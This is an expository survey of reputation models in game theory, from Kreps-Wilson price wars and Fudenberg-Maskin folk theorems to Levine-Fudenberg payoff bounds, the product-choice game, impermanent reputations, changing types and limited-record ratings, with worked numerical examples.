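A price war between a monopolist and an entrant is easiest to analyze when play is continuous and payoffs build up over time. Fighting costs the weak monopolist 1 per unit of time. If the entrant gives in with *t* units of time left, the monopolist gains *a* per unit of time, or *at* in total. The expected gain just covers the cost if the entrant gives in at a rate of 1/(*at*). The weak entrant loses 1 − *b* per unit of time by fighting and would gain *bt* if the monopolist gave in, so it is willing to continue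 if the monopolist gives in at a rate of (1 − *b*)/(*bt*). With Selten's payoffs and ten units of time left, these rates are 1/15 for the entrant and 1/10 for the monopolist. If either side were likely to give in sooner, the other would keep fighting and wait for it to do so.

As the price war goes on, each side becomes more convinced that the other is strong. Let p be the probability that the monopolist is strong and r the probability that the entrant is. During the war the two stay in balance according to

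p = r^(a(1 − b)/b),

which is p = r^(3/2) with Selten's payoffs. If the initial beliefs are out of balance, the side with too weak a reputation may give in at once.

For example, suppose each side is strong with probability 1/10. The entrant's reputation r is then too weak, because balance would require r to be about 0.22. The entrant gives in immediately with an overall probability of about 54%, and if it fights instead, r rises to 0.22. The weak monopolist earns about 0.8 per unit of time on average, compared with 1.5 if everyone knew that the entrant was weak. A weak entrant expects to earn nothing. If the price war is still going when a tenth of the time is left, both sides must be strong, because any weak player would have given in by then.

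A war of attrition arises only if both sides can benefit later from their reputations. Kreps and Wilson compared this case with one where the monopolist meets a series of different entrants, all with the same unknown payoffs. The first entrant has no later rounds in which to profit from seeming strong, so it nearly always stays out if it is weak. A weak monopolist may still fight the first few entrants that come in, to discourage weak entrants from pretending to be strong.

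### One reputation and two opponents

In the chain-store game, a price war in one town helps the monopolist in all the others. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, find that this effect can reverse when the opponents also have reputations and the contests happen at the same time.

In one model, a central player negotiates separately with two opponents. In each negotiation, the two sides hold out until one concedes, and the other gets the larger share. Any of the three players may be a commitment type, which never concedes. The central player has the same type in both negotiations and everyone sees every concession, so if it concedes to one opponent, the other learns that it is not a commitment type.

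With only two players, the one more likely to be stubborn does better. If one is stubborn with probability 20% and the other with probability 10%, the second concedes immediately half the time. When a central player negotiates with two opponents, linking the negotiations changes how well it does only if one of the opponents is more likely to be stubborn than it is.

That opponent can then wait while the other two bargain. Any concession by the central player would now settle both disputes at once, so it will keep holding out only if the weaker opponent concedes faster than usual. These faster concessions build the weaker opponent's reputation during the contest, so it has less need to concede at the start. The central player may have to concede immediately instead.

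The central player never gains from the link. It loses if its reputation lies between those of its opponents, even when all three players are almost certainly not stubborn. If it has the weakest reputation, its total payoff is unchanged, but the stronger opponent loses and the weaker one gains. When the central player's reputation is the middle one, the weakest player gains most if the central player has more at stake in the other dispute. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that this could help small creditors when a government restructures its debt, or a small union when a firm is also negotiating with a large one. These examples illustrate the theory but do not test it.

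### Choosing the odd types

In each of these models the theorist decides what the unusual type does. A type that always fights entry leads to deterrence, and one that plays tit-for-tat leads to cooperation. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a well-chosen small doubt could produce any result, and they admitted that game theory provides no basis for choosing the doubt.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved this suspicion in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. The theorem covers any outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. A long enough game with a last round has an equilibrium close to that outcome, provided that each player has some chance, however small, of being irrational in the right way.

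In the prisoner's dilemma above, for instance, Row might defect in every third round while Column always cooperates. Row would average about 1.17 per round and Column 0.33. Suppose each player has a tiny chance of being a type that follows this pattern and defects forever once anyone departs from it. Normal players then have a reason to follow the pattern too, until near the end of the game. So the model can support an unfair arrangement as easily as the fair one that tit-for-tat produces.

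This removes much of the advantage that models with hidden types seemed to have over infinitely repeated games, where almost anything can happen in equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin still see some use in the approach, because we can judge an equilibrium by how plausible the irrationality it requires is. For example, a firm that fights every entrant is more plausible than one that fights only in every seventh town.

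Milgrom and Roberts proposed a test of this sort, which favours types whose presence leads to behaviour that does not refute them. They also found that their result still holds when some other types are added. For example, deterrence still works if entrants suspect that the monopolist will fight only until a certain number of towns remain, as long as they also give some probability to a monopolist that always fights. Later results allow many types at once if the player with a reputation is patient enough.

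They also gave reasons to expect that some firms in real markets would fight entry automatically. Such a firm might be playing a larger game in which fighting is profitable, or be run by a group of people whose decisions do not follow one consistent aim. It might wrongly believe that entrants simply expect the past to repeat itself. Or it might have found a way to commit itself to fighting.

### A commitment that others see imperfectly

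The last of these reasons raises the question of whether a monopolist that could bind itself would choose to fight. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, found that it might not. In their model, there is a small probability that the monopolist has a device that binds it to a complete plan for all the towns. Entrants receive a signal of the plan that is almost always right but could mistakenly show any other plan. This small change restores Selten's result in full, so every entrant comes in and the monopolist never fights.

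In equilibrium, the entrants have already worked out which plan a committed monopolist would choose. If the signal shows a different plan, they attribute it to error, so the monopolist cannot change their expectations by choosing another plan.

Suppose the plan the entrants expect includes some price wars, and consider the last town where it calls for one. All later entrants will come in anyway, so an uncommitted monopolist would accept entry in this town. In the earlier towns it would have copied the committed monopolist, so the entrants have learned nothing about which type they face. The entrant in this town therefore expects a price war only with the prior probability p₀, which Adolph and Wolfstetter assume is below b, and it comes in. The committed monopolist then has to fight a price war that deters nobody, and it would have done better with a plan that accepted entry there. This rules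 out any plan that includes a price war.

This is a serious problem for the idea that tough types are firms that have committed themselves to a plan, since outsiders rarely see a firm's internal contracts perfectly. It does not affect the other explanations of toughness. An owner who enjoys price wars has not chosen a plan, and Kreps and Wilson's result still holds for such types. The counterexample excludes plans that leave some responses to chance. In simpler games, such plans can restore the value of a commitment, and Adolph and Wolfstetter accept that the same might happen in theirs.

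### Deterrence without any doubt about payoffs

Trockel avoided odd types by reordering Selten's game so that the monopolist moves first in each town. He argued that the new order does not change the monopolist's problem. If the entrant stays out, the planned response has no effect, so the monopolist can plan as if entry were certain.

With this change, the entrant has to form a belief about a decision the monopolist has already made. If it believes the monopolist has decided to fight, it stays out, and the monopolist never has to carry out the decision. This is now a sequential equilibrium even though everyone knows the payoffs. Past price wars can lead entrants to expect this equilibrium instead of the one in which they all enter. Reputation here is a shared expectation about which equilibrium the players are in, and the entrants learn nothing about the monopolist's type.

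Trockel's version avoids the objection that the types are arbitrary, but it has many equilibria and gives no way to tell which one will occur. He saw having many equilibria as an advantage, because sensible people can draw different lessons from the same events.

A more damaging weakness is that the deterrence fails if players can make small mistakes. If the entrant in the last town is certain to stay out, the monopolist loses nothing by planning to fight. But even a slight chance that the entrant will come in by accident makes it better to plan to accept, and the induction starts again from there. Trockel acknowledged that under Selten's stricter test, which allows for such mistakes, peaceful entry is still the only equilibrium. In Kreps and Wilson's game, by contrast, a weak monopolist with enough towns left would fight even an entrant that came in by accident.

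## How much a reputation is worth to a patient player

Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the right unusual types can support almost any outcome, so the accuracy of a prediction may depend on a guess about what players suspect. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a large class of games in which that guess hardly matters. In these games, one long-lived player faces a series of short-lived players, each of whom sees everything that happened before.

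Their result uses the Stackelberg payoff, the most a player could earn by publicly committing to one action, its Stackelberg action, before the others choose. In the chain-store game, the monopolist would commit to fighting and earn *a* in every town. Suppose the short-lived players give some positive probability, however small, to a commitment type that always plays the Stackelberg action. Then a normal type that is patient enough earns close to the Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium, even though it cannot commit to any action.

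### A firm that is tempted to cut corners

Mailath and Samuelson explain the theorem with what they call the product-choice game. A firm meets a new customer each period and chooses high or low effort. The customer chooses a customised or a standard product without knowing how hard the firm will work.

| Firm's effort | Customised product (firm, customer) | Standard product (firm, customer) |
|---|---|---|
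| High | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whichever product the customer buys, the firm earns 1 more from low effort than from high effort. If the probability of high effort is h, the customer expects a payoff of 3h from the customised product and 2h + (1 − h) = 1 + h from the standard one. The customised product is therefore better for the customer when h is above 1/2, and the two are equally good when h is exactly 1/2.

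If the firm and the customer play only once, the firm puts in low effort, the customer buys the standard product and each gets 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, it would sell customised products and earn 2, its Stackelberg payoff.

Repetition alone does not determine which of these payoffs to expect. When everyone knows the firm's payoffs and the game never ends, a patient firm can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium. In the equilibrium where it earns 1, the firm always exerts low effort, as customers expect.

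### Counting the doubtful customers

Now suppose customers think there is a 1% chance (p₀ = 0.01) that the firm is a commitment type that always makes high effort. For any Nash equilibrium, we can ask what a normal firm would earn if it ignored its equilibrium strategy and made high effort in every period.

A customer buys the standard product only if they think high effort is at most 50% likely. If the firm then exerts high effort, the probability customers assign to the committed type at least doubles, as it did after a price war that an entrant had thought at most 50% likely. When customers expect high effort and the firm exerts it, that probability may rise by less or stay the same, but it never falls.

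Starting from 0.01, the belief reaches 0.64 after six doublings (0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.64). The committed type alone then makes high effort more than 50% likely, so every later customer buys the customised product. At most six customers therefore ever buy the standard product. The firm earns 0 from each of them and 2 from every other customer.

The firm does worst if all six come at the start, because early payoffs have the most weight. Its discounted average payoff per period is then 2δ⁶, which is about 1.88 at δ = 0.99 and 1.06 at δ = 0.9. A normal firm could always choose high effort forever, so its equilibrium strategy must earn at least this much.

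The same count gives the firm's guaranteed average for other priors.

| Prior p₀ | Most customers who can buy the standard product | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1/100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1/1000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A guarantee below 1 is useless, since the firm can earn at least 1 by never making an effort. With a prior of 1/100, the guarantee is useful only when δ is above about 0.89. Wolitzky points out that for any fixed δ the guarantee vanishes as the prior approaches zero, though only slowly.

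The argument also works when the game has a last period, although with known payoffs backward induction would lead to low effort and standard products in every period. If the game lasts a thousand periods and the firm does not discount, six doubtful customers reduce its average payoff only from 2 to 1.988.

*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the theorem depends on a player who expects, with high probability, to play many periods. A risk of closure has the same effect as impatience. If the firm with δ = 0.99 and a prior of 1/100 also had a 5% chance of closing after each period, its guarantee would drop from 1.88 to about 1.38.

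### Why the theorist no longer has to pick the types

The count used only one of the customers' beliefs, the 1% probability they gave to the committed type. The limit would still be six customers if they also thought there was a 30% chance that the firm never makes an effort, and some chance that it makes an effort only on Mondays. The theorist doesn't choose which type matters, because the firm's and customers' payoffs determine the Stackelberg action.

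This is a good answer to the charge of hand-picking, but the theorem assumes without justification that customers give the committed type some probability. It also applies to short-lived customers, whereas Fudenberg and Maskin's result is about games in which every player is long-lived.

Levine and Fudenberg could say so much because they looked for a result that holds in every equilibrium instead of solving the game. Kreps and Wilson worked out what each player does in each town, and they had to rule out equilibria with strange beliefs. In Levine and Fudenberg's argument, a firm that always exerts high effort does only what the committed type would do, so customers can always apply Bayes' rule to what they see.

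The theorem also assumes less about the players' reasoning than backward induction does. Wolitzky notes that it holds even without an equilibrium, as long as customers respond sensibly to some strategy that the normal firm might follow, and the firm responds sensibly to customers who behave like that.

A different objection is that a committed firm is artificial. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) points out that such a firm behaves the same way even if it becomes more patient or starts with a better reputation, whereas a real firm might change its behaviour. The paper instead gives every type its own costs and incentives and uses these to work out what a reputation is worth. The type with the lowest costs then behaves differently from the classic committed type.

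### When customers see only reviews

The doubling argument fails if customers cannot see effort directly. Suppose they see one review per period, which is favourable with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. A hard-working firm will sometimes get a bad review, which lowers customers' belief that it is committed. Fudenberg and Levine (1992) extended the theorem to such cases in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, using more advanced probability theory. Mailath and Samuelson present a shorter proof by Olivier Gossner, which replaces the count of doublings with a limit on how wrong customers' forecasts can be.

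Gossner measures the error of a forecast by its relative entropy. If an outcome x has true probability t(x) and the forecast gives it f(x), the error is

Σ t(x) log(t(x)/f(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and log is the natural logarithm. The error is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise.

Suppose the firm always makes high effort, and customers initially give probability p₀ to its being a type that always does so. The probability f(x) that they assign to any series of reviews x is then at least p₀ times its true probability t(x). The ratio t(x)/f(x) is therefore at most 1/p₀, and the error in forecasting the whole series is at most log(1/p₀), however long the series is. For p₀ = 0.01, this bound is about 4.6.

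The error for a whole series equals the sum of the expected errors in each period, so the expected errors in all the customers' forecasts add up to at most 4.6. When effort is visible, a customer who thinks high effort is at most 50% likely adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to that total. Since 4.6/0.69 is about 6.6, there can be at most six such customers, as before.

With reviews, the same customer expects a favourable review at most half the time, while the true figure is two thirds. That error is only about 0.057, so the total allows about 81 doubtful customers on average. Gossner's method still guarantees the firm about 1.84 at δ = 0.999, but at δ = 0.99 it guarantees less than 1, which is too low to be useful.

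Noisy reviews therefore make a reputation slower to build, but they may also make doubt about the firm's type matter more. Mailath and Samuelson report that with reviews this noisy and known payoffs, the only equilibrium outcome is low effort in every period, so the firm earns 1 however patient it is. A 1% chance that the firm is committed raises this to nearly 2. When effort was visible, a patient firm could earn 2 in some equilibria without this doubt.

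The 1992 theorem also covers types that behave well only some of the time, since each period's effort is a noisy sign of the firm's habit. Customers would buy the customised product from a firm that chose high effort with probability 2/3 each period, and that firm would average 7/3, more than the 2 it gets from constant effort. If customers give some probability to enough types like this, a very patient firm is guaranteed nearly 5/2, which is what it would earn by committing to high effort just over half the time. Fudenberg and Levine also give an upper bound, and when the record is informative enough, the two bounds usually meet at this payoff.

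### Records that teach customers too little

The proof relies on customers learning something whenever they are wrong about the firm. Mailath and Samuelson describe a purchase game in which customers can be wrong without learning anything. The customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only after a sale. If there is no sale, both get 0. If there is a sale, high effort gives each of them 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1.

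If customers expect low effort, they do not buy, so the firm never gets the chance to prove them wrong. In one equilibrium, the firm earns 0 forever, even though it might be committed to high effort. The chain-store monopolist does not have this problem, because an entrant who wrongly expects it to give in will enter, and later entrants will learn from the price war that follows. Levine and Fudenberg recognised the difficulty and gave a modified theorem for games in which different strategies can look the same to observers.

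Customers may also see only part of a long record. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) identifies a class of games in which a patient player is sure of its commitment payoff even if each short-lived player remembers only a few periods. Earlier proofs needed unlimited or at least long memories, because belief in the committed type no longer builds up steadily when customers forget. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), however, finds equilibria in which a patient seller does very badly when buyers see a limited part of its record and also learn from other buyers' choices.

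News from outside the game can also weaken the bound. Suppose customers in the product-choice game see effort perfectly and also get a report each period on whether the firm is committed or normal. These reports gradually expose a normal firm, however hard it works. Mailath and Samuelson give the payoff that a very patient firm is still guaranteed. It is about 1.77 if each report is wrong 40% of the time and about 1.02 if each is wrong 30% of the time. If reports are wrong less than about 22% of the time, the firm has no guarantee. Reputation survives moderately informative reports because customers who expect low effort but see high effort still become much more confident that the firm is committed.

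Wolitzky reports a 2020 result by Harry Pei that the guarantee can fail when customers care about the type itself. Diners, for example, want a restaurant whose cook is both talented and hard-working. Constant effort might convince them that the cook works hard, but also make them think the cook has little talent. The guarantee still holds if diners have only two options and greater effort always goes with greater talent in a suitable sense.

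### A guaranteed payoff does not mean good behaviour

The theorem gives a minimum for what the firm earns, but it does not guarantee that the firm makes high effort. The proof uses a plan of high effort in every period only to calculate what that plan would earn. The firm's equilibrium strategy may be quite different, as long as it earns as much.

Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, worked out how rarely a very patient normal firm could make high effort. With the payoffs above, it could do so as little as one third of the time. In two thirds of the periods, the firm makes high effort with probability 1/2, the customer buys the customised product, and the firm averages 2.5. In the remaining third, the firm makes low effort, the customer expects this and buys the standard product, and the firm gets 1. Its overall average is 2, which equals its Stackelberg payoff.

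Customers average about 1.33 in this equilibrium, compared with 3 if the firm always made high effort. The firm earns 2 either way. Li and Pei show that any frequency of high effort between one third and one is possible, so the theorem can determine the firm's profit almost exactly while leaving the customers' payoff largely undetermined.

More demanding customers narrow the range. If they bought the customised product only when high effort was at least 75% likely, the lowest possible frequency would rise from one third to 60%. Li and Pei conclude that a government could encourage effort by taxing customised products or subsidising standard ones, since customers would then need to be more confident of high effort before buying a customised one. A greater temptation to cut corners widens the range.

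In the entry game, a small subsidy to entrants makes the monopolist fight more often in the worst equilibrium, because entrants are harder to deter. If the subsidy is so large that entrants come in regardless, the monopolist stops fighting.

Customers may also never come to believe that the firm is committed. As with the early price wars, they learn nothing about the firm's type from high effort if they think a normal firm would exert it too, but they buy the customised product anyway. The guarantee is for the firm's average payoff, assessed at the start of the game, so the firm's reputation can still fade in the long run.

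### When the other player also looks ahead

A short-lived customer who expects high effort today has no reason to think about what the firm will do later, but a long-lived customer might worry about how the firm will react to a purchase. If the firm always behaves well, this customer can become convinced that it will keep doing so as long as both sides continue as before, but still can't learn from that record what the firm would do if the customer did something new.

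Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from Klaus Schmidt in which this worry ruins the value of a reputation. Two patient players, Row and Column, play the following game infinitely many times. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row would like to commit to Top, because Column's best reply is Left, which gives both players 10. Column thinks there is an 80% chance that Row is normal, a 10% chance that Row always plays Top, and a 10% chance that Row is an enforcer. An enforcer plays Top as long as Column alternates between Left and Right, and switches to Bottom forever if Column deviates.

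In one equilibrium, Column alternates and Row always plays Top, so Column averages 9.5 and Row averages 1.5. Column is certain that Row will play Top in the next period, and in every second period it could gain 1 by playing Left instead of Right. But if Row is the enforcer, Column would then get at most 1 in each later period. Playing Left throughout is therefore worth at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, which is less than 9.5, so Column continues to alternate. Row cannot reassure Column that it is not the enforcer, because all three types have behaved the same way so far.

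This fear disappears if the Stackelberg action already holds the other player to the lowest payoff that anyone could force on it. Schmidt called these games of conflicting interests, and showed that a player who is much more patient than its opponent then earns close to its Stackelberg payoff. In the chain-store game, for example, an entrant facing a certain price war does best to stay out and earn 0, and no punishment could push it below that. In the product-choice game, however, a customer who trusts a hard-working firm gets 3 and could be forced down to 1, so the customer has something to lose. Against long-lived opponents, the theory therefore provides stronger payoff guarantees for a player with a reputation for hurting them than for one with a reputation for treating them well.

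*Reputation in perturbed repeated games* gives a weaker guarantee for other games. A long-lived opponent will not forever accept less than the lowest payoff that could be forced on it, which limits how badly it can respond to a committed player. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. Each gets 3 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's and 0 if they go separately. A very patient player who might be committed to their favourite place is guaranteed an average of at least 9/4, compared with a Stackelberg payoff of 3. This bound holds whatever other types are possible.

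If both players are equally patient, even shared interests may not help. *On Reputation with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, studies a game in which both players get 1 if Row plays Top and Column plays Left, and 0 otherwise. Row may be committed to Top. The game has equilibria in which Column nevertheless plays Right for a very long time. In each period Row plays Bottom with a tiny probability, and if Column has played Left in that period, both get 0 forever after. This small risk of a large loss keeps Column from playing Left. As the players become very patient, such an equilibrium can hold both of them to an average payoff of 1/(1 + log(1/p₀)), which is about 0.18 when p₀ is 1/100.

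A little noise removes these bad equilibria. If Column sometimes misreads Row's move, an apparent Bottom is probably an error when Row was very likely to play Top. Column's belief that Row is the committed type then hardly changes, so the players cannot base a drastic punishment on the move as proof that Row is normal. Cripps and colleagues show that each player's worst equilibrium payoff approaches 1 as both become more patient, for any positive prior. Noise can therefore restore the value of a reputation between two long-lived players, even though it slowed the firm down when its customers were short-lived.

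More elaborate commitment types can also restore the guarantee, and even raise it above the Stackelberg payoff. Mailath and Samuelson describe a type that punishes its opponent for any departure from a chosen pattern, with each punishment longer than the last. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 1, the pattern is for Row to defect in every second round while Column always cooperates. If Column is patient and Row much more so, Row could average nearly 1.25 and leave Column with little more than 0, provided Column suspects from the start that Row may be this type. Mailath and Samuelson think such types seem less natural than a firm that always works hard, and they call for a better theory of which commitment types are likely.

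## Why reputations wear away when behaviour is seen imperfectly

A patient firm's payoff guarantee does not tell us whether its thousandth customer will still think the firm may be committed to high effort. If customers see effort directly, they may well think so, because a normal firm can have reason to work hard forever when one lapse would expose it. Its customers then never learn its type. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved that when customers see only noisy signs of a normal firm's effort, they eventually become almost certain that it is normal.

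### What the theorem assumes

In the product-choice game with one public review per period, the theorem requires every kind of review to be possible whatever the firm does, so that no single bad review proves low effort. It also requires that if the firm stuck to one level of effort, the share of favourable reviews would eventually show which level it was.

The remaining assumption is that customers have a single best reply to the behaviour a normal firm imitates, and that the behaviour and the reply together are not an equilibrium of the one-period game. High effort meets this condition, because a firm does better to cut corners when its customer trusts it. But a reputation for low effort could last forever, because a normal firm would have no reason to depart from it.

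Under these assumptions, the belief that a normal firm is committed falls to zero with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium, however patient the firm is.

### How small lapses add up

If a normal firm always worked as hard as a committed one, both types would produce the same reviews, and customers would learn nothing from them. A bad review would not change customers' belief about the firm's type, nor their purchases if those depended only on that belief. The firm would then gain nothing from effort, which costs it 1 per period, so it would stop working hard. A normal firm must therefore cut corners at least some of the time, and customers keep learning something about its type from the reviews.

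Customers might also punish bad reviews directly, without changing their belief about the type. The full proof, which is by contradiction, allows for this.

1. Customers' belief must settle down. A Bayesian's belief today is the average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow, and a probability that moves in this way eventually stops moving much.
2. Suppose it settles above zero although the firm is normal. New reviews no longer shift it, so customers must expect nearly the same effort from both types, which means high effort.
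3. They therefore buy the customised product whatever the latest review was.
4. The firm comes to realise this. Low effort now earns it 1 more and costs it almost nothing later, so it cuts corners. Customers can work this out, so they cannot be expecting high effort after all.

A single lapse can do little immediate harm to a firm's reputation. Suppose that reviews are favourable 90% of the time after high effort and 30% of the time after low effort. Customers think the firm is equally likely to be committed to high effort or normal, and they know that a normal firm would choose low effort at random in one period out of fifty. A bad review lowers their belief that the firm is committed only from 50% to about 47%. But if the firm is normal, that belief will typically fall to about 32% after a thousand reviews and to about 1 in 2,300 after ten thousand.

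When customers see effort directly, the first lapse reduces to zero their belief that the firm is the committed type. The theorem still applies, however, if the committed type itself randomises. If it works hard three quarters of the time, for instance, one period of low effort does not rule out that the firm is committed.

In these examples, the firm can work out what its customers believe from the public record. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, extended the result to a long-lived observer whose beliefs are private, such as a client who remembers dealings that the firm cannot see. The firm might then not know when a lapse would have little consequence. They showed that if the client keeps acting as though convinced, the firm eventually becomes sure that the client is convinced, and the argument still holds. They also found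 that a single limit on how slowly reputations can disappear applies to all equilibria of a given game.

### How a temporary reputation can still be worth so much

Let p be the chance of a favourable review after high effort and q the chance after low effort, so that p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 in the example above. If everyone knows that the firm is normal, it will work hard only if bad reviews cost it future sales. High effort costs 1 and makes a bad review 60 percentage points less likely, so each bad review must cost the firm at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Even a hard-working firm gets a bad review one time in ten, so it loses about 0.17 per period on average. The most that a patient firm can earn is therefore

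2 − (1 − p)/(p − q) = 2 − 0.1/0.6 ≈ 1.83.

Cripps and colleagues describe a simple equilibrium that reaches this payoff. The firm works hard with probability 1/2 in every period, which leaves customers indifferent between the two products. They always buy the customised one after a good review and buy it less often after a bad one, about 7% of the time at δ = 0.9.

This equilibrium also shows why the theorem requires customers to have a single best reply. If the committed type worked hard exactly half the time, a normal firm with δ above 5/6 could copy it forever without revealing its own type.

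A 1% chance that the firm always works hard guarantees a patient enough firm a payoff of nearly 2, which is more than it could ever earn if customers knew its type. At δ = 0.999, Gossner's method puts the guaranteed payoff at about 1.96. But the theorem also applies to this firm, so its reputation will still disappear.

The two results are compatible because the payoff bound holds the prior fixed and gives the patience the firm needs, while the impermanence theorem holds the firm's patience fixed and describes how customers' belief changes over time. With δ at 0.999, the guarantee exceeds 1.83 only while customers put the chance of a committed firm above about 1 in 150 million. If the firm is normal, their belief eventually falls below that level and stays there, but this may take so long that it hardly affects the present value of the firm's payoffs at the start of the game.

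Behaviour changes along with beliefs. Mailath and Samuelson explain that with the previous section's noisier reviews, which were right only two thirds of the time, a patient firm can expect an average payoff above 1.75 and still end up putting in low effort in every period. A lucky run of good reviews can revive its reputation for a while, but this happens less often as time goes on.

A customer would therefore do better to arrive early than late. Cripps and colleagues think the late stages matter because outside observers often come across a firm without knowing how old it is, and because a government might care equally about all of the firm's customers. They conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the uncertainty about types.

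### Types that change

The theorem depends on customers receiving endless evidence about a firm that never changes. Real firms get new managers and owners, sometimes under the same name, and customers may not notice. The possibility of such changes can preserve reputations, because a firm then has to keep showing that it has not changed.

Holmström (1982) studied a related effect with a manager whose talent nobody knows, including the manager. Employers pay according to past results, so the manager works harder at first to seem talented. This incentive disappears as employers become sure of the manager's talent, but it can persist if talent keeps changing.

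Mailath and Samuelson's earlier paper, *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), applies the idea to a firm that wants to show it is not inept. An inept firm never makes an effort. Customers pay a price equal to the probability they assign to a good outcome. In this illustration, a good outcome has a 90% chance after high effort and a 30% chance after low effort. If customers are 99.99% sure that the firm is competent, one bad outcome lowers this only to 99.93%. The price hardly changes, so the firm has no reason to keep making a high effort.

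This undermines effort at lower levels of belief as well. At any level where a competent firm would stop working, customers pay the lowest price and learn nothing more. The firm therefore has no reason to work to reach that level, and the same reasoning applies at the level below. If prices depend only on customers' belief about the firm, a competent firm never starts making an effort.

Now suppose a new firm secretly takes over in 5% of periods, and half of these new firms are inept. Customers can never be more than about 96% sure that the firm is competent, and one bad outcome at that level lowers the figure to 77%. With δ = 0.99, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard, at least if effort costs less than about 0.025 on a scale where a good outcome is worth 1 to the customer. A firm can therefore benefit from its customers' fear that an inept firm might replace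 it.

The kind of news customers receive also affects when a firm invests in quality. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2012) considered a firm whose quality changes from time to time and is more likely to be high if the firm has been investing. If news consists of breakthroughs that only a high-quality product can have, each one lifts the firm's reputation to the top, after which it drifts down until the next. The firm may invest whenever its reputation is low. When news consists of breakdowns that only a low-quality product can have, there can be an equilibrium in which the firm invests only while its reputation is high. After a breakdown it stops investing, and customers expect this, so they never trust it again.

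### A cycle of trust and betrayal

Changing types can also lead a firm to build trust, abuse it and start again. Phelan (2006) found such cycles in *Public Trust and Government Betrayal*, and Mailath and Samuelson adapt his model to the product-choice game. In their version, customers see effort perfectly but do not see when a new firm takes over.

Suppose this happens in 10% of periods, half of the new firms are committed to high effort, and δ is 0.99. The table follows a firm from its last period of low effort.

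| Periods of high effort since the last betrayal | Belief that the firm is committed | Chance that a normal firm works hard | Total chance of high effort | Chance that the customer buys the customised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 47% | 50% | 44% |
| 1 | 14% | 42% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 0% | 59% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 95% | 0% | 95% | 100% |

After a betrayal, customers' belief that the firm is committed falls to 5% instead of zero, since a committed firm may just have taken over. Distrust therefore cannot last, because even if customers planned to punish a betrayal forever, a single period of high effort would suggest a change of management and tempt them back.

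A normal firm works hard some of the time while its reputation is low. After three periods of high effort, it is certain to cheat. Customers know this, but the customised product is still worth buying because enough of the firms with that record are committed to high effort. A longer clean record makes customers more confident that the firm is committed, but it does not protect them if the firm is normal.

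Changes of type can also preserve the payoff guarantee. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, derived a minimum payoff that holds after every possible history, so a bad run of reviews cannot destroy the value of a reputation. The belief that the firm is committed never falls to zero, because a new, committed firm may have taken over.

This helps only if changes are rare. With the same 90% and 30% reviews, δ = 0.999 and 1% of new firms committed, the bound guarantees a normal firm about 1.89 at any point in the game if the firm changes once in a thousand periods on average. If it changes once in ten periods, the guarantee is only about 1.01, because past reviews then reveal too little about the current firm.

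### Short records and coarse ratings

Reputations can also survive because customers see too little to work out a firm's type. In a simple version of a model by Liu (2011), each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous period. A normal firm cheats whenever its last action was high effort. After low effort, it chooses high effort with probability 1/2, so winning back trust takes two periods on average.

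At δ = 0.9, customers always buy the customised product after high effort and buy it 44% of the time after low effort. A normal firm exerts high effort in only one period out of three, and never for a customer who has just seen it do so. Customers still buy because at least half of all firms in this version are committed, and because a single past action cannot reveal the normal firm's pattern. A customer who saw ten periods would probably spot it. In Liu's full model, customers can pay to see more of the record.

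In *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (2014), Liu and Skrzypacz let customers see everything from the last K periods. A normal firm cheats as soon as its visible record is clean, and then needs K good periods in a row to restore it. If K is large enough, a very patient firm earns close to its Stackelberg payoff from any point in this cycle.

Whether a firm goes through such cycles depends partly on which customers are most tempting to cheat. Liu and Skrzypacz assume that cutting corners saves a firm more when customers trust it. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* assumes that it saves less. In that case, a firm willing to work hard to win back distrustful customers should be even more willing to work hard for trusting ones, so it never gains by throwing away a good reputation and restoring it later.

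In that paper, customers see how often the firm made high or low effort in the last K periods, but not in what order. One example is eBay's display of positive and negative ratings from the last six months. A longer memory can then make customers worse off. Suppose K is 10 and a normal firm cuts corners in every tenth period. A customer who sees one lapse in the last ten periods knows the firm is normal, but puts the chance of low effort today at only about 10%. The customer therefore still trusts the firm, which can repeat the lapse every ten periods without losing that trust.

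If customers' memory is short enough, this pattern is impossible, because one lapse is too large a part of the record they see. A patient firm then works hard in almost every period that matters for its payoff. This is true in every equilibrium, whereas customers who see a firm's whole history in order may still do badly in some equilibria.

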